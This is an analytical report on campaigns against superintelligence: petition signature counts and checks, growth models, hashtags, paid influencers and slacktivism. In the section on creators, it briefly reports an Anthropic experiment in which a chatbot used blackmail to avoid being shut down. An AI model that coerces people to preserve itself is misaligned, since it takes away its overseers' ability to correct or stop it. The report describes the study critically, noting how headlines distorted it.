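For the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute sought signatories from well outside the AI field. The launch press release, republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also lists Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore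 and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. By November the signatories also included seven former members of Congress from both parties and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Such a list gives journalists an odd pairing of names to put in a headline and helps readers on either side of politics find someone familiar. A list of only computer scientists would do neither, even if they knew the subject well.

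The first signatories didn't all understand the demand in the same way. In the release, the AI researcher Stuart Russell says, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, but the release's headline calls it a prohibition. Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains mostly about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. The definition of superintelligence also differs between documents. Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the petition sets a higher bar of "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so a journalist who relied on the release would have described a wider ban than the one people were signing.

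### The form and the checks

Most signatories fill in a form and never deal with anyone at the institute. The form for *The MisAnthropic Statement* is typical. It has boxes for a name, email address, job title and affiliation, and the organisers then send an email that the signatory must answer to confirm.

This email shows that the signer can open that inbox, but it shows little about whether the name is real. One person with three addresses can sign three times, and an invented name will pass if the address works. The Future of Life Institute therefore also filters for spam and duplicates, and a member of its data vetting team reviews each signature before publication. The institute marks some signatures as "verified" after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration of support. The Center for AI Safety used email confirmation or personal contact for its extinction statement.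 Organisers have good reason to take extra care over well-known people, because one false signature in a Nobel laureate's name would damage a petition more than a hundred false names that nobody recognises.

Signatures on Ekō's parallel petition count toward the same total as those on the Future of Life Institute's statement. A forum user who linked to the statement on launch day thought that Ekō checked signatures less strictly. If that is right, the total combines signatures that passed different checks.

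### What the counter showed

Launch-day reports of the total were out of date within hours. The National (2025) reported more than 1,500 signatures and The Daily Beast more than 2,000. By 6:10 that evening the Future of Life Institute had announced more than 15,000, in a post reproduced in its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter then reported over 50,000. The institute's newsletter of 1 November put the number at "almost 65,000", although its headline gave "over 65,000". A month later the Future of Life Institute (2025) announced more than 120,000.

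The dates in the table are the publication dates in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter archive, so the counts for 1 November and 1 December may have been taken a day or two earlier. Each rate is the change in signatures since the row above, divided by the number of days between the two rows.

| Date | Signatures | Days since previous count | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Over 15,000 | Launch day | About 15,000 |
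| 1 November 2025 | Almost 65,000 | 10 | About 5,000 |
| 1 December 2025 | Over 120,000 | 30 | About 1,800 |
| 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | 73 | About 190 |
| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | 125 | 0 |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | 39 | About −1,600 |

The counts in the last two rows can't both come from a working counter. The figure of 134,015 comes from the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters, which still showed the same number four months later. A petition with this much publicity would surely have gained at least one signature in that time, so the list had probably stopped updating. The lower figure of 71,390 appeared on the petition's own page. The gap is 62,625 signatures, or 47% of the higher total, and none of these pages explains it.

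It may have removed many false or duplicate entries. The pause letter's count may also have dropped. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in 2023 that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* puts the total at 31,810. If both numbers were right when published, more than a third of the letter's signatures disappeared.

The petition's page may instead have gone back to an old number, which could happen if a fault restored a saved copy of the page. At November's average rate, the count would have passed 71,390 about three and a half days after the newsletter of 1 November, so the July figure fits the petition's early growth.

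Different counting rules might also explain some of the gap. Ekō's 5,000 signatures are too few to account for it, unless the higher total included many more signatures from Ekō. The higher total might have included people who never answered the confirmation email, but this is speculation.

A cautious estimate is that between 71,000 and 134,000 people had signed by the summer of 2026. The lower figure is the latest one that can be dated. It predates the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether those warnings led people to sign.

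### Why the first day matters

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute checked 8,326 petitions on the British government's petition website every day for two years (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013, *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*). Only 6% reached 500 signatures, which was enough for an official reply. Of the 534 that did, 230 got there on the day they opened, half got there within about two days, and five took more than four months.

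The government then set higher thresholds on a new site, 10,000 signatures for a reply and 100,000 for a possible debate in Parliament. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) recorded the signature counts of the site's 19,789 petitions every hour for *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*. Half of the petitions had a single signature, presumably the creator's. Only 0.7% reached 10,000 and 0.1% reached 100,000. Petitions that reached 100,000 within three months had collected an average of 3,000 signatures in their first ten hours.

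Yasseri and colleagues explain this pattern with a short equation for the number of signatures, N, after each hour, t:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

Here μ is how appealing a particular petition is, and r is how readily any petition of that age still spreads. Every signature brings in new ones, but fewer as r falls. Suppose a petition starts with 100 signatures, μ is 1, and r begins at 1 and halves every hour. The total grows to 200, 300 and 375 in the first three hours and levels off at about 477. If μ is 2, the total grows to 300, 600 and 900 and levels off at about 1,430. The petition that is twice as appealing therefore gets three times as many signatures, and most of the difference appears within a few hours. On the real site, r fell to 0.1% after ten hours.

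The British petitions had no slow start, although sociologists had expected an S-shaped curve, in which a cause gains support slowly until it has enough followers to attract everyone else. Yasseri and colleagues think this is because signing takes so little effort that many people will sign as soon as they hear of a petition, so the organiser's main problem is to reach them. About half of the site's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon drops out of sight.

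The *Statement on Superintelligence* had a similar start. It collected five times as many signatures on its first day as those successful British petitions typically did in ten hours. Its daily gains fell in every period after that, but much more slowly. Half of the petitions that Hale and colleagues recorded stopped growing within 27 days, while the institute's newsletters imply that the statement gained about 55,000 signatures in November, almost as many as in its first ten days.

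Continued promotion may explain this. The institute asked newsletter readers to sign, and a YouTube channel called Siliconversations made a video about the statement. Each new outlet reaches people who haven't heard of the petition, which can set off a new round of signing. If the lower total is correct, however, there is less to explain, because the petition would have gained only about 6,400 signatures after 1 November, assuming that the first 65,000 were all valid. Its curve would then look much more like the British ones.

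Hale and colleagues found that the first day's count predicted the final one, but this doesn't mean a campaign can guarantee success by collecting many signatures on the first day. A cause that interests many people will do well on its first day and on later days too. The institute's first day also followed weeks of recruitment. A charity with 800 prominent names ready to release starts from a very different position than a volunteer who starts a petition at home.

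### What a signature costs

The Pro-Human coalition's mass petition, "Stop the Race to Replace" (page title "Say No To Reckless AI"), has a much larger target of one million names. The *Statement on Superintelligence* was gaining about 190 names a day in the winter after its launch, and at that rate it would have taken another 12 years to get from 134,015 to a million. To reach that target, a petition needs repeated bursts of attention, large organisations that will email their members, or advertising.

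In February 2026, a month before the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. So there was money for advertising, but the announcement doesn't establish that anyone has bought adverts for the petition, or how many signatures any adverts produced. A campaign can measure this by giving each advert its own link and counting the people who arrive through it and sign.

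The cost per signature is the amount spent divided by the number of signatures gained. When a campaign pays to reach people, this equals the cost of reaching one person divided by the conversion rate, which is the share of people reached who sign. For example, Resistbot, an American service for contacting officials by text message, lets a supporter pay $500 to have the petition *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* texted to an estimated 8,420 people, or about 6 cents per person.

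If 1% of the people reached sign, each signature costs about $5.94. A million signatures would then cost $5.9 million and require reaching 100 million people, more than a quarter of the US population. If 5% sign, the cost falls to $1.19 per signature, or $1.2 million for a million signatures. Both rates are invented, and the service's users are probably more willing to sign things than most people.

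These figures overstate the advert's effect, because some of the people who signed would have found the petition anyway. If one in five would have, the cost of each additional signature rises from $5.94 to $7.42.

Team Human, a petition that appeared in autumn 2026, recruits through YouTube instead. Its signatories call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* lists creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, including the engineer Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt. One signature for every 300 subscriptions would produce a million names. However, the total counts a viewer who follows five of the channels as five subscribers, and many subscribers never watch a given video.

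### From signature to mailing list

A campaign that spends $6 on a signature usually wants to contact that person again to ask for a donation, a phone call or attendance at a march. The signature alone may not give it the right to do so. European data protection rules generally treat signing and agreeing to receive newsletters as separate decisions, so a careful organiser provides a separate box to tick. If half of the signatories tick it, a campaign that spent $5.94 per signature has spent $11.88 per contact.

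It is unclear how many signatories the Future of Life Institute has kept in this way, but the growth of its newsletter gives a rough upper limit. The newsletter had over 60,000 subscribers in November 2025, and the institute's website later advertised over 70,000. If the increase was 10,000 and every new subscriber came from the petition, that would be 7% of the higher signature total or 14% of the lower one. The real share could be higher if many old subscribers left over the same period, or if many signatories already subscribed.

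### Small petitions

Most petitions against superintelligence collect far fewer signatures. Someone named Courtney started the Resistbot petition on 10 September 2026, horrified by that week's warnings from Anthropic's researchers. About a week later it had 645 signatures, or roughly 90 a day.

*Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, on the petition site Change.org, had 292 signatures. It appeals to the authority of the *Statement on Superintelligence* but demands a ban only until global safety standards are established and publicly reviewed, with no mention of scientific consensus. On the British Parliament's website, a petition by Simon Guy Woolley for a global agreement to ban superintelligence had 63 signatures, and *Review and Regulate AI to Protect Jobs and Prevent Mass Unemployment* had 66. When researchers compared campaign messages, jobs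 did much better than extinction as a subject, but these two petitions drew almost equal support, perhaps because hardly anyone had seen either.

These totals look like failures only when compared with those of famous petitions. The Resistbot petition would have been in the top 5% on the British site that Yasseri and colleagues studied. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports that in a later period, from 2015 to 2017, 64% of British petitions got fewer than 100 signatures, while the ten largest got 30% of all signatures. The largest, for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, had 4.15 million. A few very large petitions therefore make petitioning look more productive than it is for the typical person who starts one.

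The small petitions can still have a more specific target. Courtney's asks US senators to co-sponsor one bill, Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On Parliament's website, the government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is not addressed to anyone, and no number of signatures obliges anyone to reply.

Team Human has a large audience and a plan for delivering its signatures. The organisers use the postcode on its form to send each signature to the signatory's own representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to take the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

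### What the total leaves out

The postcode matters because politicians answer to particular voters. Signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* come from around the world, and the counter doesn't separate them by country. Even if every signatory were American, there would be an average of about 160 to 310 in each of the 435 U.S. House districts, which typically have more than 700,000 residents. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition with fewer signatures than either of the statement's totals, but they came from one country and averaged about 1,200 per state. That petition also concerned a single decision, whether to let states enforce their own AI laws. These counts don't show whether legislators take notice.

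A signature count is also a poor measure of public opinion because it includes only people who agreed to sign. If ten million people saw the statement and 134,015 signed it, the other 98.7% might have disagreed, been busy, or supported a ban but disliked petitions. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen people would reveal more about public opinion than a million signatures from people who came across a petition and liked it.

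Each signature also adds one to the total, whether the person signed in ten seconds or would give up a job over the issue.

People who sign a petition may not agree with its text. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the 2023 pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. One person had not read the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

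People signed the letter to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act, and others wanted to alert the public or give companies an excuse to be cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said he weighed the letter as a whole and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

People can only sign or not sign, so those with complicated opinions have to simplify them. It would be unfair to call this dishonest, but a campaigner who cites 31,810 supporters of a six-month pause is probably overstating support for that particular policy, at least among the experts.

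The interviews are limited evidence about other petitions. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, about three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those who did were mostly experts whose names helped make the letter famous. Someone who signs after watching a video may take the demand more literally than these experts did. The pause letter was also much longer than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it contained more to disagree with.

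Even when a petition is short, people can sign it for different reasons. On Team Human's page, the creator of Joseph's Machines cites the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for signing, Lindsay Nikole cites the environment and the loss of critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos cites misinformation. All three signed a two-sentence call for international agreements to slow AI down. An agreement that limited only the most powerful systems might satisfy the creator of Joseph's Machines but do very little about the misinformation that Hoyos cites.

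## How hashtags, shared posts and paid promotion spread the message

The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* with famous names and wide press coverage. It also wanted supporters to tell their friends, so it gave them the hashtag #KeepTheFutureHuman to put on their posts.

### What a hashtag does

A hashtag is a word or phrase with a # in front of it, which social networks turn into a link. Anyone who taps the link sees other public posts with the same tag, including those by strangers. The tag also signals that the person posting belongs to a campaign. It carries a slogan that people can understand without opening the petition, and organisers can use it to estimate the number of posts.

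Hashtags mattered more for finding posts when social networks showed posts mostly in chronological order. Most networks now use software to estimate how likely each user is to watch, like or comment on a post, and show the likeliest ones first. The software can often identify a post's subject from its words and pictures, so a hashtag adds little.

Instagram now limits posts to five hashtags, and its sister network Threads allows one, according to Social Media Today. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that hashtags "don't work" to increase reach, though they remain useful for showing what a post is about and connecting it with others. A campaign can still use a hashtag as a slogan and a sign of support, but it is unlikely to bring in many new people.

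Some movements have gained much more than that from a hashtag. *#HashtagActivism* (2020), by Sarah Jackson, Moya Bailey and Brooke Foucault Welles, describes how people whom the news media had often ignored used tags such as #MeToo and #BlackLivesMatter to tell their own stories to a national audience. Many people had an experience to add to #MeToo, but nobody has experienced superintelligence, so #KeepTheFutureHuman gives people little to contribute except their agreement. A tag about losing work to AI might do better because people could add their own experiences to it.

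The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg distinguish collective action, in which organisations recruit people to a shared position, from connective action, in which people pass on a loose theme in their own words. The Occupy protests' slogan, "We are the 99 percent", is one such theme. The institute's share toolkit falls somewhere between the two, because supporters post from their own accounts but use the institute's words. This keeps the demand consistent but makes the posts less personal.

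Zeynep Tufekci raises a different worry in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange transport, food and sound equipment for a huge crowd, and that work helped them learn to make decisions together. Organisers can now use a hashtag to gather a crowd in days without that work, but the crowd may look just as strong and have no way to agree on what to do next. The Future of Life Institute has paid staff who can make those decisions, so the warning applies more to supporters who know the campaign only from their feeds.

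Reliable counts for this movement's hashtags are hard to find. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* names #AntiAI, #AISlop and #StopAI as tags in use but gives no totals, and none seem to be available for #PauseAI or #KeepTheFutureHuman. It does give figures for individual videos. A clip of a humanoid robot "shooting" someone with a fake gun in a role-play had more than 300,000 views. A TikTok compilation about people using the chatbot Grok to make deepfake images without consent had more than 2.2 million likes, though a ban on superintelligence would not address those images.

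Even a complete count of posts with a hashtag would be hard to interpret. #StopAI matches the name of a protest group, but an illustrator might also use it to complain about AI-generated pictures. Critics use a campaign's tags to mock it, one enthusiast can post fifty times, and the count misses supporters who leave the tag off.

### From a ready-made post to a signature

The toolkit makes posting easy. A supporter opens *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, picks one of the eight prewritten posts and chooses a social network from a menu. The text already contains the hashtag and a link to the petition. Organisations can also add their logos to an image template. Ideally, a friend sees the post, follows the link, signs, and perhaps uses the toolkit to post too.

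Most people drop out along the way. The table follows 1,000 supporters through these steps, using invented numbers.

| Step | Conversion rate | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Open the toolkit | – | 1,000 |
| Publish a post | 30% | 300 |
| See one of the posts | 100 people per post | 30,000 |
| Follow the link | 1% | 300 |
| Sign | 20% | 60 |
| Publish a post of their own | 10% | 6 |

Far more people drop out between seeing a post and following the link than at any other step. Doubling the share who follow the link would produce 60 more signatures, but so would doubling the share of visitors who sign, from 20% to 40%. A campaign should start with whichever rate is easiest to improve, even if fewer people drop out at that step. That might just mean shortening the form.

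The real numbers could be worse because supporters tend to have friends who think as they do. Some of the 30,000 will have signed already, and others will see the same post from several people.

### What sharing adds

How far a post spreads depends on R, the average number of new posters each poster brings in. In the table, 300 posters brought in six more, so R is 6 ÷ 300, or 0.02.

If R is below 1, each round of posting is smaller than the one before. A campaign that starts with N posters gets NR in the second round, NR² in the third, and so on. Call the total T:

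T = N + NR + NR² + NR³ + …

Multiplying T by R gives the same sum without its first term, so T − RT = N. Therefore:

T = N ÷ (1 − R)

Suppose a campaign starts with 1,000 posters. If R is 0.6, they bring in 600 more, who bring in 360, then 216, and the total approaches 2,500. If R is 0.9, the later rounds are 900, 810, 729 and so on, and the total approaches 10,000. Raising R by half therefore makes the total four times as large. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because the rounds don't shrink until the post starts to run out of new people to reach.

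With the R of 0.02 from the table, sharing adds little, raising the number of posters from 300 to about 306. Doubling R to 0.04 would raise the total to only about 313, whereas doubling the number of original posters would raise it to about 612. R would reach 0.6 if each post reached 300 people, 2% of them followed the link, 40% of those signed, and a quarter of the signatories posted.

Nobody has published a value of R for #KeepTheFutureHuman, and it wouldn't stay constant, because later posters increasingly reach people who have already seen the message. When R is low, a campaign does best to find more people to start the sharing, or to reach an audience that someone else has already built.

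### Word of mouth or broadcast

A post can reach a large audience because many people each pass it to a few friends, or because one account with a huge following publishes it. Sharad Goel and colleagues, who studied a billion sharing events on Twitter, devised a measure to tell these apart called structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two people in the tree of shares. The average is just under 2 if 99 people all share a post directly from one account, and about 34 if 100 people pass it along in a single line.

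*The Message or the Messenger?* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2017) summarizes research which found that petitions spread more from person to person than news, pictures or videos did. But the degree of person-to-person spread, called structural virality, had almost no correlation with how many times a petition was shared (0.04, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect).

On Weibo, a Chinese social network, broadcasting matters most for the most widely shared posts, according to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020). Even among posts with fewer than 3,000 shares, the median structural virality was only about 2.0 to 2.3, close to what a single broadcast would produce.

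Chan and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion for people who don't know anyone famous. They analysed 3,682 petitions on the Obama White House's website, which had collected 24.5 million signatures in total. They couldn't see who had shared each petition with whom, so they looked at when people signed. A sudden spike in signatures suggests a broadcast, such as a news report, while a smoother flow suggests that people are passing the petition on. To measure how spiky each petition was, they took every day that had more signatures than both the day before and the day after, and subtracted the higher of those two days' counts. They then added up the differences and divided by the petition's total signatures.

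For example, a petition that got 100, 400 and 200 signatures over three days would have one spike of 200 (400 − 200) and a score of about 0.29 (200 ÷ 700). The 59 petitions that reached the threshold for a White House response averaged 0.15, and the rest averaged 0.22. Of the successful petitions, 68% got more signatures on their second day than on their first, compared with 38% of the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a petition with few signatures will have relatively large spikes by chance alone, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. Emailing a large mailing list several days in a row could also produce a smooth flow of signatures. The second-day result is more useful to organisers because they have it early enough to act on it.

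The movement's most widely seen message, Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, got more than 100 million views. According to a CNN interview cited in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), a critical commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Coxon had worked on the wording with several friends and arranged for people to share the post first, but was still surprised by how far it went.

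Elon Musk, who controls X, called the episode a "psyop", or psychological operation. 虎嗅网 found that neither those who suspected manipulation nor those who expected disaster had produced conclusive evidence. Arranging for a few friends to help promote a post is ordinary campaigning, and it can't explain 100 million views, since many posts get the same help and reach few people.

### Borrowing a creator's audience

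ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single paid collaboration with another YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

This comparison mostly shows that SciShow already had an audience and ControlAI did not. Without knowing what ControlAI paid, we can't calculate the cost per view, and view counts don't show how many viewers signed. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the group pays creators because the public knows little about the danger and many people get their information from creators.

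Other groups train or fund creators instead of buying a single episode. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects through a digital media programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they make must be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work. Her audience, which is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora, might never come across a think tank's statement.

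In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. 虎嗅网 reported that part of the job was to "build the amplifier network" of creators and people who cut long videos into short clips.

Creators also have to compete for attention in ranked feeds, which can distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, so Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it got 10 million views. Few people would learn from the title that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately blocked almost every legitimate way out for the model, or that they had never seen such behaviour in real use.

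### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare the costs of different kinds of video. They estimated that promoting an existing YouTube video costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or about a dollar for eight minutes of viewing. A Super Bowl advert costs about the same per minute, since $8 million buys 30 seconds in front of 120 million people, or 60 million minutes of viewing.

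Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. They calculated these minutes by multiplying viewing time by scores for the audience's influence, how well the video conveys its message and their own agreement with that message. The scores varied widely between channels, and one low-scoring creator recalculated the figure for their own short videos and got 389 instead of 18. The estimates are too rough to rank individual channels, but they give some reason to think that people who choose to watch a long video are cheaper to reach than people who see an advert.

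### Protect What's Human

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, that "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Initial spending ranged from six to seven figures in each state, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). At eight minutes per dollar, the full $8 million would buy about 64 million minutes, or roughly two minutes for every resident of the five states. The $8 million was a ceiling announced on launch day, and the institute may have spent less.

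The adverts are about family and work. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with "the friends and mentors, teachers and coaches" who shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. In another, the narrator says that "our hands built America". Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'* that this advert ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued an AI company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

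None of the lines that Hardin or Combs quotes mentions superintelligence. The institute's multimillion-dollar campaign thus promotes regulation rather than the prohibition that the petition and its hashtag call for. The institute may well have focused on jobs and children because that message is easier to accept, but people persuaded by the adverts may not know about the proposed ban, let alone support it.

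### Influencers paid by the other side

Opponents of regulation also pay for posts. Build American AI is an advocacy group that grew out of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the new group would run adverts on issues while the super PAC spent on candidates.

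Build American AI has reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI and describe Chinese AI as a threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relied on a WIRED investigation. 虎嗅网, citing the same investigation, reports that the going rate for a TikTok video was $5,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the super PAC's donors, but OpenAI told WIRED that the company itself had no organisational ties to the super PAC and had given it no money.

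A second network operates on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to link to articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry. Some attacked "AI doomers", and others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China.

The evidence comes from the shortened links in these posts, which send the reader to a tracking address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign, then almost instantly to the article. Model Republic traced the tracking address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click, sign-up or donation. The payment gives influencers a reason to write whatever gets people to click, whether or not they believe it.

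Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, and it inferred its finding about payment from the links. Only one post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, so Urban Legend seems to work for clients who disagree with one another.

*Bleeding the Future*, by the organisers of the QuitGPT boycott, cites the payments as a reason for politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. It also asks supporters to spread the word on social media.

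### Who has to say they were paid

Viewers often cannot tell that a political post is an advert. American law requires influencers to disclose when they are paid to promote a product, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that rule, exempts political messages. No other federal regulation requires disclosure for these messages. Four states do, but only for state and local elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026).

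TikTok bans paid political content, which can make payments harder for viewers to notice. One influencer said that he and a candidate's campaign had agreed to disclose a payment in the comments, because TikTok removes posts that it recognises as paid. The disclosure ended up among hidden comments, where hardly anyone would look.

In June 2026, Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill that would require disclosure from anyone paid by a candidate or political committee. As described, it would do little about posts on AI, because ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Build American AI are advocacy groups, not candidates or political committees.

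Although the sponsorship was disclosed, a critic at fromjason.xyz objected that Hank Green, the host of SciShow, recommended ControlAI to viewers at the end of a video it had financed. Sponsors normally pay to appear beside a programme, but ControlAI paid for one about its own cause. The video's warning about AI drew some of the 1.8 million views, yet Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions on AI.

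### Is it still a grassroots movement?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. He accuses wealthy donors of astroturfing, or manufacturing opposition to AI and disguising it as a popular movement. Sacks has an interest in the matter because he launched an AI super PAC.

虎嗅网 accuses both sides of using paid promotion. It reports that People First, a public relations firm working on Protect What's Human, sought construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to post for the campaign, and paid them per post however few followers they had. It also reports that the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder refused an offer from a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client. The firm wanted a video warning that AI would kill everyone, and had already written the script, including which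 papers to cite and how frightened to look.

These accounts are second-hand, and nobody has identified the client, which may not be one of the groups campaigning against superintelligence. But if 虎嗅网's description of People First is right, it is awkward for a campaign that promises to bring ordinary Americans' voices into the debate. A teacher who accepts a fee may still sincerely worry about AI, but a viewer who doesn't know about the fee will give the teacher's words more weight than they deserve.

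This has gone badly wrong in election campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a woman from Missouri who complained in paid videos about the cost of living "here in Michigan". Her videos came from the same kind of business, in which firms pay many little-known people to publish almost identical posts in the hope that one will spread widely. The share toolkit also produces many almost identical posts, but its users are volunteers, and their posts link to a petition that anyone can trace to the institute.

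The groups deny that money makes their cause artificial. The Future of Life Institute describes Protect What's Human as "pro-human" rather than anti-technology, and says it is responding to heavy spending by technology companies' political committees. Its spokesman, Ben Cumming, points to supporters ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. By October 2026, the industry no longer had a clear financial advantage. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become major spenders.

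Paid promotion makes view counts and post counts poor evidence of popular feeling, because a group with enough money can buy both. But it doesn't prove that support is fake. Unions and charities have long bought adverts, and people can sincerely adopt a cause they learn about from one. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says the money has also harmed the field by splitting it into two camps. Policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, she says, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

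## From signing to marching, boycotting and organising

Views are easier to buy than people's free time, so whether supporters give up time, money or comfort for a campaign is better evidence of their commitment than the number of posts or signatures.

### Does easy support replace harder action?

Slacktivism is the claim that easy online support replaces more demanding action. Someone signs a petition, feels they have done their part and skips the march. The opposite is also plausible, because people who sign may start to see themselves as supporters and look for more to do.

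People who believe the claim often point to Save Darfur, a Facebook group that opposed the mass killing in western Sudan. In *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich studied the group's records of donations and recruits. Fewer than 1% of its 1.2 million members gave money. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* reports that the group raised nearly $100,000 in almost three years, which is about 8 cents per member.

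That is a very low conversion rate, but it doesn't show that joining the group stopped anyone from giving. Suppose 1,000 people join an online group and 10 of them later donate. If only 5 of the 1,000 would have donated without joining, the group produced 5 extra donors, but if 20 would have, it led to 10 fewer. The conversion rate is 1% in both cases, and the Save Darfur records don't include the comparable people outside the group that we would need to tell which is closer to what happened.

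Experiments can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who gets a chance to show support. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, reports several. It defines slacktivism as a "relatively costless, token display of support" by someone unwilling to make a real effort (quoted in Governance Across Borders' *Online slacktivism*, 2014). The experiments tested whether it matters if other people see the display.

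*Slacktivist behavior*, by Ben Messaoud, describes an experiment in which some participants got a poppy to wear, which in Canada is a sign of support for war veterans. Others got a poppy in an envelope, and a control group got nothing. When asked afterwards for a donation, people with a poppy in an envelope gave 86 cents on average, people who wore one gave 34 cents, and the control group gave 15 cents. The difference between those who wore a poppy and the control group could have been due to chance.

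People who wore the poppy gave no less than people who had never received one, but not much more either, while people who got theirs in an envelope did give much more. Kristofferson and colleagues think this is because wearing a poppy already satisfies the wish to look good, while someone with a poppy in an envelope has only their own values to live up to. In another experiment, they used a pin as the public token and a fridge magnet as the private one, then asked for five minutes of people's time instead of money. How connected people felt to the cause also affected what they did next. Good Authority's *Does slacktivism work?*, which summarises the experiments, says that people who start with a token sometimes do engage more deeply.

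A share toolkit encourages people to show their support publicly. If the poppy result carries over, a campaign should ask for a donation or a phone call just after someone fills in a form alone at home, before inviting them to tell their friends. It is far from certain that the result does carry over, since the experiment involved less than a dollar and a cause that most Canadians already respect.

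For *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, Lee and Hsieh (2013) asked 759 people for their views on gun control after the mass shooting in Aurora, Colorado, and let them sign a petition for or against it. Some participants could then donate to charity. Those who had signed were more likely to donate to a charity related to the petition, while those who hadn't gave more to an unrelated charity, perhaps to make up for having declined.

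Smithsonian Magazine's *Facebook Likes Might Be Hurting How Much People Actually Give to Charity* (2013) presented this experiment as a warning about slacktivism, but the result suggests the opposite for the cause people had signed for. However, participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may already have been keener on the cause.

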